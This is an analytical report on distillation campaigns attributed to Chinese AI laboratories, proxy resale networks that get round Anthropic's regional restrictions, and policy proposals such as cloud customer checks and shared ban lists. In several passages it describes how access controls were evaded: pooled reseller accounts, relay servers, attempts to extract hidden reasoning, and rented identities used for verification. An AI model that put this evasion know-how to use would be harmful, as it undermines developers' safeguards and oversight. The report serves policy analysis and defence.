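Anthropic says it attributed each of the February campaigns "with high confidence". It relied on network addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure, and in some cases on information from other companies that had seen the same actors. It has not published the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Publishing them would expose customers' data and show evaders how they were detected.

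Because resellers pool their customers' requests in shared accounts, Anthropic's counts of each laboratory's requests are harder to trust than its identification of the laboratories. If one account carries requests from a laboratory, a games studio and a student, knowing that the laboratory is a customer doesn't show which requests it sent. Anthropic has to separate them by content and metadata, and it hasn't said how often it gets this wrong.

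MiniMax's product roadmap was public, so an outsider can at least compare it with Anthropic's account. There is also good public evidence that distillation from American models is common in China. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that companies and universities had used OpenAI's models and other American tools to build training data for Alibaba's Qwen models and other systems. Some companies had developed software to automate the work. This evidence makes Anthropic's accusations more believable, but it doesn't show who controlled any particular account.

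In their September advisory, the American security agencies accuse six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu (under its international name, Z.AI) and StepFun. They say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory goes beyond Anthropic's findings, as it includes StepFun, which Anthropic had not named, and also covers models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

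The advisory's timeline is wrong, however. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, months after R1 came out in January. DeepSeek could have used Sonnet 4.5 for a later version of V3, so the mistake may only be in the dates. It still matters, because this is one of the few details in the advisory that readers can check.

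### Alibaba and the other laboratories

In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of running a distillation campaign against it. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* quotes Anthropic calling the campaign "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date". Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

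In its September report, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. This period overlaps with the one in the letter, so the two counts can't be added together. If the letter's count was complete, at least 122 million of the exchanges came after 5 June. That would be about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the rate in the letter. Either the campaign grew sharply around the time of the accusation, or Anthropic later found a lot of traffic it had missed. Both explanations raise doubts about how quickly Anthropic could stop the campaign.

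Bans disrupted Alibaba's access only briefly. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

The September report covers seven laboratories. The daily averages below are for the periods Anthropic measured, so they don't show how active each laboratory was over the whole year.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
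| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| MiniMax, SenseTime | | No count given | |

DeepSeek's 14 days in July produced about 80 times as many exchanges as the whole campaign Anthropic had disclosed in February.

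Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot also secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' output. As a result, some of the people Anthropic most wants to exclude used Claude without knowing it or having to evade any restrictions themselves. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a single person in Chengdu. A DeepSeek customer was working with data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry, and the requests exposed live passwords for a government database.

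SenseTime's purchases of recorded conversations could be even harder to prevent, because the buyer never contacts Anthropic and so there is no account to ban. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that the trade in other people's conversations is harder to stop.

### OpenAI's and Google's accusations

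OpenAI made similar claims before Anthropic did. In a memo to a US congressional committee on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. OpenAI said DeepSeek was using new methods to avoid detection and routing requests through third-party services that hid where they came from.

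Google reported that month that it had disrupted attempts to extract Gemini's reasoning, including a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. That is fewer than Anthropic attributed even to DeepSeek in its February disclosure. According to The Hacker News, Google said such attacks mainly threaten model developers and service providers and do not typically put ordinary users at risk.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes the July campaign. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests, about four each, to try to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI attributed a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot, but it wasn't sure that all the operators were working together. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI gave no hard evidence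 for the connection to Moonshot. OpenAI also didn't say how many of the attempts had succeeded.

The weakest of these accusations came in October, when The Information reported, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Sources also said Anthropic's stronger defences had pushed the laboratories towards OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that nobody has published logs, account records or training data to support this. If the sources are right, some of the distillation that Anthropic prevented moved to OpenAI.

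### How the accused responded

Alibaba had no comment on the June letter, according to Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. In July, before the September accusations, Moonshot denied that it had created its Kimi K3 model through distillation. That denial doesn't answer the accusations, since a laboratory could collect Claude's answers without basing a whole model on them.

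China's commerce ministry gave the fullest reply on 9 September, after the American advisory. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard.

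The ministry is right about the technique, and Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate. Anthropic objects to covert distillation of a competitor's model through false identities and stolen cards, and the ministry didn't address that in its argument. A US official told Reuters that at a private meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told American officials they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

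The charge of a double standard is stronger against Anthropic. Music publishers are suing the company for allegedly copying song lyrics without a licence to train Claude, and one claim covers more than 20,000 songs. Anthropic says its copying was fair use. A court could accept that defence and still find that opening thousands of accounts under false names was wrong, but Chinese laboratories are understandably unimpressed when Anthropic objects to others training on its work.

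### Who are the proxy networks for?

Qian argues that Chinese laboratories are only a handful of customers in a much larger resale market of ordinary users. She thinks Anthropic's February disclosure and an April White House memo misread this market by treating the proxy networks as something a few of those laboratories designed to extract American models. Uren (2026) agrees in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, calling the distillation campaigns an offshoot of this market and the recorded conversations a "happy by-product".

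Qian is somewhat unfair to Anthropic. In February, Anthropic wrote that the laboratories used commercial services that resell access, and that one network also carried unrelated customers' requests. But the headline figure of 24,000 accounts gives the impression that all of them belonged to the laboratories. If the 24,000 include that network, which had more than 20,000 accounts, most of them were in a pool that other customers also used.

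Anthropic's later findings mostly support Qian. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as one would expect if a commercial supplier had several large customers. The relay servers that Team Cymru found looked more like the work of small businesses than of a laboratory. MiniMax's shell company is the clearest counterexample, because Anthropic says the laboratory built that service itself. Even that service sold access to outsiders, which was necessary if the aim was to collect their conversations.

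The laboratories could still account for a large share of the traffic. A programmer who sends 200 requests a day on 22 days a month would send 4,400 a month. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges in three months, or about 50 million a month, would match the use of about 11,000 such programmers. If 20,000 people in China used resold Claude that heavily, Alibaba's campaign would equal more than half of their combined use, but if 200,000 did, it would equal about 6%. Nobody knows the real number of users, so Qian's claim is much better supported for the number of customers than for the volume of requests.

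Anthropic's new defences provide a test of her view. They cut the data distillers collected by an estimated 90% to 99%, so if resellers depended mainly on laboratories, they should have lost much of their business. Yet in November brokers were still paying Indonesians to open accounts, and customers such as Liu were still buying them. A few weeks may be too short a time for sellers to give up, and resellers may have kept some laboratories as customers for OpenAI's models. So far, though, the trade looks as if it could survive without the laboratories.

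## How much do the restrictions reduce use, and who is wrongly shut out?

The survival of the resale trade shows that people in unsupported countries still get in, but not how many others have given up. To measure what a restriction achieves, one has to compare use under it with the use there would have been without it:

reduction = 1 − (use with the restriction ÷ use without it)

Nobody can directly measure how much a restriction reduces use, because no developer publishes how many people use its models despite the restriction, and nobody can observe how many would use them without it. If 100,000 people in Russia use Claude and 120,000 would do so if Anthropic let them, the restriction has cut the number of users by 17%. If a million would, the cut is 90%. Anthropic doesn't break down its 11.4 million bans by country. By 12 November 2026, when its revised policy took effect, it had not said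 how many people it had asked for identity documents, or how many of those it had then banned.

Researchers have to estimate how much people would use a model without the restriction, based on either similar countries that have no restriction or the same country before a block began. The most careful estimates are for ChatGPT in 2022 and 2023, when its controls were much easier to get around than Claude's are now.

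### ChatGPT in Chinese research papers

Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve" and "intricate" far more often than scientists do. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, used this to estimate how often scientists had ChatGPT polish their abstracts, including in countries where OpenAI doesn't offer it. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts from before its release and trained software to tell the originals from the polished versions. Then they applied the software to about 340,000 preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review.

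By August 2023 the software detected ChatGPT in 22.3% of preprints from China, compared with 11.1% of those from countries where OpenAI allowed its use. The table shows the gap between unsupported and supported countries after adjusting for field and month. A positive number means scientists in unsupported countries used ChatGPT more.

| Period | Biology and medicine | Computing, physics and other fields |
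|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 to 5 February 2023 | 0.0 points | −2.1 points (could be chance) |
| 30 November 2022 to March 2024 | +7.9 points | +2.2 points |

The first row covers the weeks when ChatGPT was the only major chatbot open to the public, so there is little doubt about which model people used. But they had hardly started using it. The published regression implies that the software flagged just under 3% of biomedical abstracts in those weeks, compared with about 2% before ChatGPT existed. There was too little use for a restriction to visibly reduce, so the zero in that row is weak evidence about whether restrictions work.

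The second row is more useful, but it doesn't show how much scientists in China would have used ChatGPT without the restriction. People who have to publish in a foreign language have more reason to use ChatGPT, and over 80% of the preprints from unsupported countries came from China. Bao and colleagues therefore also made a comparison limited to Asian countries where English isn't an official language, such as China and South Korea. Use was still 2.2 points higher in the restricted countries.

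That comparison assumes that Chinese and Korean scientists wanted ChatGPT about equally, which may be wrong. But only extraordinarily high demand in China could have hidden a large effect. If the restriction halved use there, then without the restriction about 45% of Chinese preprints would have shown signs of ChatGPT, four times the rate in supported countries. The comparison could easily have missed a reduction of a tenth.

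The gap appeared before Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of August 2023, so Chinese chatbots don't explain the early gap. After that date, it is harder to be sure the software was detecting ChatGPT.

The result doesn't transfer easily to Claude in 2026. Opening a ChatGPT account then required a phone number and an internet address in a permitted country, but not a passport. Polishing an abstract also takes only a few minutes, so one student with a working account could do it for a whole laboratory, whereas a programmer who relies on Claude all day needs an account that lasts. The 187 papers that relied on unauthorised resellers suggest that scientists may also be unusually determined to get access. The study is good evidence that weak regional controls did little to stop light use by motivated people.

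### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the block at the end of the month. Because the block was sudden, economists could compare Italian programmers' work before and after it, with programmers in nearby countries as a control group.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that output fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered. That figure doesn't deserve much weight, because it covers only software releases by programmers who listed an employer on their profile, and they published releases on about one day in 40. Their other activity showed no significant change.

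Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They followed more than 36,000 programmers and found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of their work. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT block, perhaps because they no longer had ChatGPT's mistakes to fix. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate analysis of the same block, found that Italian programmers' productivity fell by 8.7%.

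None of these figures measures how much people used ChatGPT. A programmer whose output held steady may have bypassed the block, never needed ChatGPT much, or switched to GitHub Copilot, which still worked.

On the first working day of Italy's ChatGPT block, searches for VPNs there rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale, then fell back over the next three days. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought in 2023 that people had looked for a way round the block and found one. That seems likely, although the searches came from all Italian internet users, and a search doesn't prove that anyone reached ChatGPT.

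The Italian case shows how quickly people react to a block, but not how many would persist through several obstacles or for longer than a month. A VPN could be enough in Italy, but a Russian who wants Claude also needs a foreign phone number and a way to pay, and may then have to show a passport.

### Traces in Anthropic's own figures

People who disguise their location still show up in a developer's statistics, but under the wrong country. Singapore's figures likely include some of them. Hong Kong users have mostly signed up for Claude through Singapore internet addresses, according to CNews, and the Chinese companies that kept using Claude after the ownership rule often did so through Singapore subsidiaries.

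Anthropic has said that people in Singapore use Claude more per head than Americans do, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). The same was true of South Korea and Australia, though, and nobody has suggested that they are major routes into China. Singapore is rich, uses English at work, and has many programmers and regional head offices, so its high use can be explained without access from China.

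Singapore's small population also makes its figure easy to distort. If 100,000 people elsewhere appeared to connect from Singapore, which has about six million residents, they would add 1.7 users per 100 residents, compared with only 0.03 if they appeared to connect from the United States. Disguised users could therefore make up a noticeable part of Singapore's total, but the published comparison can't show whether they do.

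Even Anthropic might struggle to tell users in Singapore from disguised users in China. The two countries share a time zone, so working hours don't distinguish them, and many Singaporeans write in Chinese. The bans of October 2026 offer a better test. If use per person fell in Singapore that month but held steady in South Korea, the most likely reason would be the loss of disguised users.

Anthropic's revenue gives another rough indication. Customers it later restricted accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue, which Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) calculates as $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion for the first nine months of 2026. According to the prospectus, finding and investigating violations takes time, and Anthropic counts these customers' payments as revenue until it acts.

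This money paid for use that the restrictions failed to prevent, at least for a while, but it doesn't measure total ban evasion. According to Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, the violations include unauthorised resale and use in unsupported countries, but the prospectus covers customers worldwide, and some may have broken other rules. The sum also excludes users Anthropic never caught and those who used stolen keys or free credits.

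Russia probably accounts for little of it, although Russian users have supplied many of the public complaints. Vedomosti reports an estimate that Russian spending on foreign AI models through Chinese intermediaries is 100 to 150 million roubles a month. At 80 roubles to the dollar, that is less than $2 million, or about 1% of what the restricted customers were paying Anthropic each month. Russians who bought their own subscriptions would add to this, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

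### What Russian users report

In November 2026 the IT blogger Sergei Ris polled 410 people about Claude, according to Inc. Russia. Fifty of the 76 who had shown a Russian document lost access (66%), compared with 16 of the 33 who had shown a foreign one (48%).

People who have just lost an account have more reason to answer a poll like this than people whose account still works, which can greatly inflate the ban rate. If Anthropic had banned only 32% of the people it checked, but those people were four times as likely to respond, the poll would have shown a ban rate of about 65%. There could also be some bias the other way, since people who lost access to Claude may have stopped reading about it.

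The comparison between Russian and foreign documents is less vulnerable to this bias, which would probably affect both groups. But the groups are small, so a gap this wide would come up by chance about one time in ten even if the type of document made no difference.

Neither percentage is an error rate, because both can include people whom Anthropic's rules exclude, such as someone who lives in Moscow and shows a Russian passport. To count mistakes, a poll would have to establish where respondents lived and whom they worked for.

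A second November poll asked 297 users of the Russian technology site Habr how they connected. Among those who used a private server abroad, 71% had run into bans, compared with 65% of those who got round the block in other ways. These respondents also chose to take part, so the poll mainly suggests that neither group reliably avoided bans.

Ivan Kopylov of MWS AI told the news agency TASS that about nine in ten active accounts in Russia had faced some restriction, from a request for identification to a full ban. The most widely repeated figure, that 90% of Russian users lost access, overstates this. The CNews headline counted every restricted account as lost. MWS AI based its estimate on industry contacts, social media posts and a survey of people who pay for AI services. Anthropic has not confirmed the estimate.

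Kopylov also said that fewer than 5% of the users asked to verify had succeeded. In Ris's poll, 34% of those who showed a Russian document kept their access. Both figures could be right if fewer than 15% of the people Anthropic asked sent documents, which is possible because many Russians would expect to fail. But UA.News gives the 5% as a share of those who sent documents. If that is correct, the two figures are incompatible unless they describe very different groups.

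### Lost accounts and other models

The restrictions had more effect after October 2026 than before. The Russians who lost access that month included subscribers who paid $200 a month and had used Claude from the same foreign address for more than a year, Inc. Russia reports. A department head at Yandex and a product director at the state-controlled bank Sber, who works on the bank's AI agent, published their ban letters. So Anthropic had failed for at least a year to stop customers who made little effort to vary their behaviour, and then banned many of them within days.

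Earlier enforcement was much lighter. A wave of bans in May hit several hundred Russians. Artur Koltsov, who co-founded a Russian marketplace for AI models, estimated at the time that up to 20–30% of professional development teams in Russia used Claude, according to RB.ru, a Russian business site. He sells access to such models and may overstate their popularity, but even if the true share was a fraction of his estimate, a few hundred bans would have made little difference to the total number of users.

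In China, the strongest signs of the restrictions' effect on use are the experiences of individual customers. Xiaopai Liu lost nearly 20 accounts, and Macheng Shen paid for one he could never open. Liu responded by adding three Gemini accounts, although Google doesn't offer Gemini in China either, so a fall in Claude use doesn't necessarily mean a fall in the use of frontier AI.

Many Russians have also moved to OpenAI, according to Inc. Russia, although it doesn't support Russia. Nobody has measured how many people moved to each service, but an invented example shows how much this matters. In it, 100 people lose access to Claude. Twenty get back in, 40 switch to ChatGPT, 30 switch to a Chinese model and 10 stop using AI.

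| What one measures | Users before | Users after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| American frontier models | 100 | 60 | 40% |
| Any AI model | 100 | 90 | 10% |

Anthropic could truthfully report the first figure, which is the right one for judging how well the company protects Claude from distillation. The second is relevant to the claim that the restrictions keep certain people from using advanced American AI, because those 40 people have moved to another developer.

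The third row matters most to users, because they lose something by switching even if the new model is just as good. Kirill Pshinnik, co-founder of the Russian online university Zerocoder, told RB.ru that people had spent months building up prompts, code and project notes inside Claude, and that losing these hurt more than losing the subscription. After that loss, some may not return even if they can.

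### Bans that look like mistakes

Under Anthropic's rules, a regional ban is a mistake only if the user was in a supported place and didn't work for an excluded organisation. Most bans of people in Moscow or Hong Kong are therefore correct under those rules, however harmless the people were. The Yandex and Sber employees would be excluded even if they lived in Spain.

The clearest apparent mistake involves a Russian in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. He wrote on Reddit that he was there on a four-year visa and regularly used Claude Code for work. When Anthropic asked him to verify his identity, he uploaded his Russian passport and immediately lost his account, two days after paying for another month. The Insider found similar reports in the replies from Russians in Armenia and other countries. It also described a man who appealed his ban without success, but he appeared to be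 in Russia, so his ban fits the rules.

Anthropic has not said that Russian citizenship is grounds for a ban, as the Russian tabloid site Life.ru points out. All the details of the individual cases come from the users themselves. No journalist has reported seeing the New Zealand man's visa or account records, and he may not know everything Anthropic considered.

There are several possible explanations besides his nationality. Anthropic may already have had other evidence against him when it asked for his documents. He may work remotely for a Russian company. He may also have opened the account before he left Russia. That is a ground for a ban, and Anthropic's help page doesn't say whether it still applies after the user moves abroad. If it does, many emigrants are breaking a rule that no longer serves a purpose in their case.

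Showing a Russian document probably doesn't trigger an automatic ban. UA.News reports in *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* that some users passed the check with Russian driving licences, which suggest residence in Russia at least as strongly as passports do. In Ris's poll, 26 people showed Russian documents and kept their access. Reports about Chinese passports are just as mixed. A Russian passport could still be one factor in a ban, and that would be enough to get emigrants wrongly banned.

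Yuri Brisov, a partner at the advisory firm Digital & Analogue Partners, told Kommersant that he saw no sign of a campaign specifically against Russians. He thinks they are indirect victims of Anthropic's efforts to stop disguised connections and irregular payments. His view fits complaints from the United States, where customers on corporate plans also reported losing accounts in the spring, according to iGuides, a Russian technology site. Others blamed their loss of access on a new device or their employer's VPN. An ordinary company VPN can look much like the VPNs people in Hong Kong use to get around the restrictions.

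People who lost accounts in the autumn wrote that appeals rarely corrected such mistakes. Kommersant reported in October that Anthropic often upheld its decision and called it final. UA.News also mentions failed appeals by people who said they lived in supported countries. Users whose appeals succeed have less reason to post about it, so these reports probably make the process look worse than it is.

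The only official figures cover the first half of 2026, before the autumn bans, and include bans of every kind. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 0.4% of the total. This is roughly the minimum number of mistaken bans, since many people never appealed. If their bans were mistaken as often as those of people who did appeal, the total would be about 1.2 million. The real number is probably far lower, because many of the banned accounts were presumably disposable, but the published figures leave it very uncertain.

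In appeals over regional bans, reviewers may also have no good way to confirm where someone lives. Anthropic could remove some of the doubt by publishing separate figures for these appeals, including how many people sent proof of residence.

Refunds and data recovery for wrongly banned customers also seem to vary. In the spring, iGuides reported that Anthropic was refunding unused subscriptions but that users couldn't recover their data. By October, Anthropic was offering some of them an export of their conversations. How much they can export may depend on the reason for the ban, according to the Russian state news site Vesti.

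By November, CNews was reporting that Russian middlemen had begun recruiting workers from countries such as Tajikistan, Kazakhstan and Armenia at building sites and factories to pass identity checks in place of the real account holders. Nobody knows how often this works. When it does, a user in Moscow keeps access that an emigrant in Auckland could lose by showing his own passport.

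## Would checks on resellers, cloud platforms and risky capabilities work better?

Anthropic wrongly blocks some users and misses others it should block, partly because it has to judge users mostly from their accounts. Cloud platforms and other developers have information that Anthropic lacks, and some proposals would make them use or share it. Another proposal would check only the people who want help with dangerous work.

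### Making intermediaries know their customers

Banks must establish who their customers are and who controls them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out enough computing power to train a frontier model. They argued that a government has finer control over rented computing than over exported chips, because the provider can suspend a customer at any time. Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, added that providers could keep records for regulators, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules.

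Both papers are mainly about people who train large models. A transfer station only forwards messages and can run on a small rented server, so a duty that applies only above a high threshold of computing power would not cover it.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a broader rule in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024). It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. The Bureau was worried about hackers, but the problem it described is much like ban evasion, because hackers move quickly to replacement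 servers and use resellers who may not record who they are.

This could have exposed some of the shell companies and foreign subsidiaries that buy Claude through a cloud platform. It would have done less about transfer stations, which probably wouldn't have had to identify their buyers, because the proposal covered the rental of servers on which customers run their own software and transfer stations sell a model's answers. American hosts would have had to identify foreign operators who rented servers from them, but Team Cymru found relays on 457 networks, and operators could have moved to hosts outside the rule.

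The Bureau couldn't say how many foreign resellers there were. It assumed that about half of American providers had at least one, and that each of those providers would need about three weeks of a manager's time and ten hours of a lawyer's time to teach resellers the rules. That cost would be negligible for Amazon but might be noticeable for a small hosting company. Some commenters on an earlier version doubted that the checks would work at all, because malicious users know how to avoid them.

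The proposal has never taken effect, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). President Trump revoked the order behind its AI reporting requirements in January 2025. But the older order behind its identity checks still appears in the Federal Register (2026) notice that continued the underlying national emergency, so Commerce could presumably still finalize the identity checks.

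The US government imposed customer checks in November 2026, but their purpose was to control access to chips. Chinese companies that can't buy the best American chips had been renting them in other countries. The new rule is meant to stop them from getting around export restrictions that way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

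Anyone who sends advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

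The supplier is also expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to treat that as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Anthropic would need much the same information from a cloud platform to enforce its ownership rule in Singapore.

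The rule may even apply to some use of American models. It requires a licence when rented computing power is used to train or supply models for restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). On a broad reading, that would include a data centre in Malaysia that ran Claude for Chinese-owned customers. But few resellers would come near the threshold. Alibaba's campaign sent about 35 exchanges a second at its peak, and it isn't clear that even this would need 760 chips. The licence requirement also doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States.

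The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. The Bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau has now claimed some of that authority although the bill has not passed.

| Measure | What it would do | Progress |
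|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, 2024 | Make American clouds and their foreign resellers identify foreign customers | Not enacted |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce control remote use of restricted technology | Passed the House 369–22 in January 2026, not law |
| Cloud Security Act | Let clouds voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce | Introduced in June 2026 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, revised | Permanently ban China from buying or remotely using the most advanced chips | Under discussion for the annual defence bill |
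| Commerce rule, November 2026 | License foreign data centres' large-scale service to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |

Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) covers the House vote, IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) covers the June bill, and Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) covers the discussions in Congress.

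None of these measures was written to deal with people who buy Claude accounts. Requiring cloud platforms to establish who owns their business customers would still be worthwhile, because it would close the route that Ant reportedly used through Singapore. The burden would fall on every foreign business that had to document its owners. An unauthorised reseller in China who takes payment in yuan has no more reason to obey an American identification rule than to obey Anthropic's terms.

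### Sharing what developers know about banned accounts

When OpenAI bans someone, Anthropic normally doesn't find out, and the person can start again on Claude with a clean record. The companies share some technical details, but the US government wants them to share more.

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent government departments a memo on distillation. He blamed foreign entities, mostly in China, for campaigns "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection" (quoted in the Asia Times). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) lists the memo's four commitments. The administration would tell American AI companies about the tactics and actors it knew of, help them coordinate with each other, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

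The memo was a non-binding policy statement and came with no sanctions, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued in *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) that the memo needed specific ways to hold offenders accountable.

The government has since issued more instructions and accusations than penalties. A presidential memorandum in June told senior officials, including the NSA director, to work with companies on protecting models from theft and copying (Government Executive, 2026). In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). The security agencies' advisory, whose dates are muddled, followed in September. A bill introduced in October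 would have the standards institute NIST write voluntary guidance on detecting distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

Competition law has discouraged the companies from sharing information. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed among themselves which customers to refuse, they could look like a cartel. Bloomberg reported in April that they were sharing little about distillation because they weren't sure what the law allowed. Just Security's article argues that courts would probably accept narrow exchanges of security information, but that cautious company lawyers will slow these exchanges until regulators confirm they are allowed. American regulators gave that assurance for cybersecurity information in 2014, and Congress wrote it into law the following year. The Law Reform Institute has asked for similar guidance on distillation.

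That guidance should distinguish between sharing evidence and sharing decisions. If OpenAI tells Anthropic that a network address belongs to a fraud ring, Anthropic can investigate and decide for itself. But if both automatically ban everyone on a shared list, one company's mistake shuts an innocent person out of both services.

Such a list could include many honest users by mistake. In the earlier invented example, if the developer shared the details of every flagged account, more than two-thirds would belong to honest users. Sharing only the accounts it banned after a second check would cut the number of honest users on the list from 99,500 to 4,975.

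Companies can share phone numbers as hashes, scrambled versions that match only if the originals match, but hashing alone doesn't keep the numbers private. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash all of them within a minute, so anyone with the list of hashes could recover the numbers. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, as long as someone trustworthy keeps the key.

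Developers might benefit most from sharing a list of passports used to verify accounts that were later banned. OpenAI allows one verification per person, but the same Indonesian villager can verify one account at OpenAI and another at Anthropic. An operator who wanted 1,000 verified accounts at each of three developers could manage with 1,000 recruits now, and would need up to 3,000 if the developers compared records. But a recruit who once took a selfie for $1.63 could lose access to every major AI service, perhaps without knowing why, so a shared list would need an expiry date and a way to appeal.

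### Checking people only for dangerous work

Most people who evade bans want help with programming. If a developer required separate permission for its most dangerous capabilities, it could worry less about who these people are. Someone who bought a pooled account would then get the ordinary model with its ordinary safeguards, however well the reseller hid the buyer's identity.

OpenAI already does this for hacking through Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted security researchers, and Anthropic accepts applications from researchers who need fewer safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations for securing their own software.

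Few people need such access, so the developer can examine each applicant properly. If 20,000 people applied and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take 10,000 hours, or a year's work for five to six full-time staff. Reviewing 10 million ordinary users the same way would occupy nearly 2,800 full-time staff for a year.

A rented identity would defeat this check if the developer asks only for a passport and a selfie. More elaborate biometrics might not help either. Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project, identified people by scanning their irises, and Qian notes that scans collected in Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30.

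A villager with a genuine passport would have much more trouble showing that they were a security researcher. The developer can ask for an employer's confirmation, published work or a description of the systems the applicant has permission to test. A real researcher could still rent out their access, but they would risk their career as well as their account. Selecting organisations makes illicit access harder still, because a criminal would have to bribe an employee, break into the organisation or persuade Anthropic that a fake security company was real.

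Security research programmes were among the routes that operators exploited most often before Anthropic tightened verification, though Anthropic didn't say how many false researchers it had found. These programmes attract the people they should exclude, so developers need to keep checking members after admitting them. With a few thousand members, a developer can look closely at what each one does, and should notice if a "researcher's" account suddenly starts serving dozens of strangers.

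Honest outsiders bear most of the burden of these checks. A self-taught security tester in Nairobi may be as skilled as someone at a large company but have nobody to vouch for them. Researchers in unsupported countries presumably couldn't apply at all.

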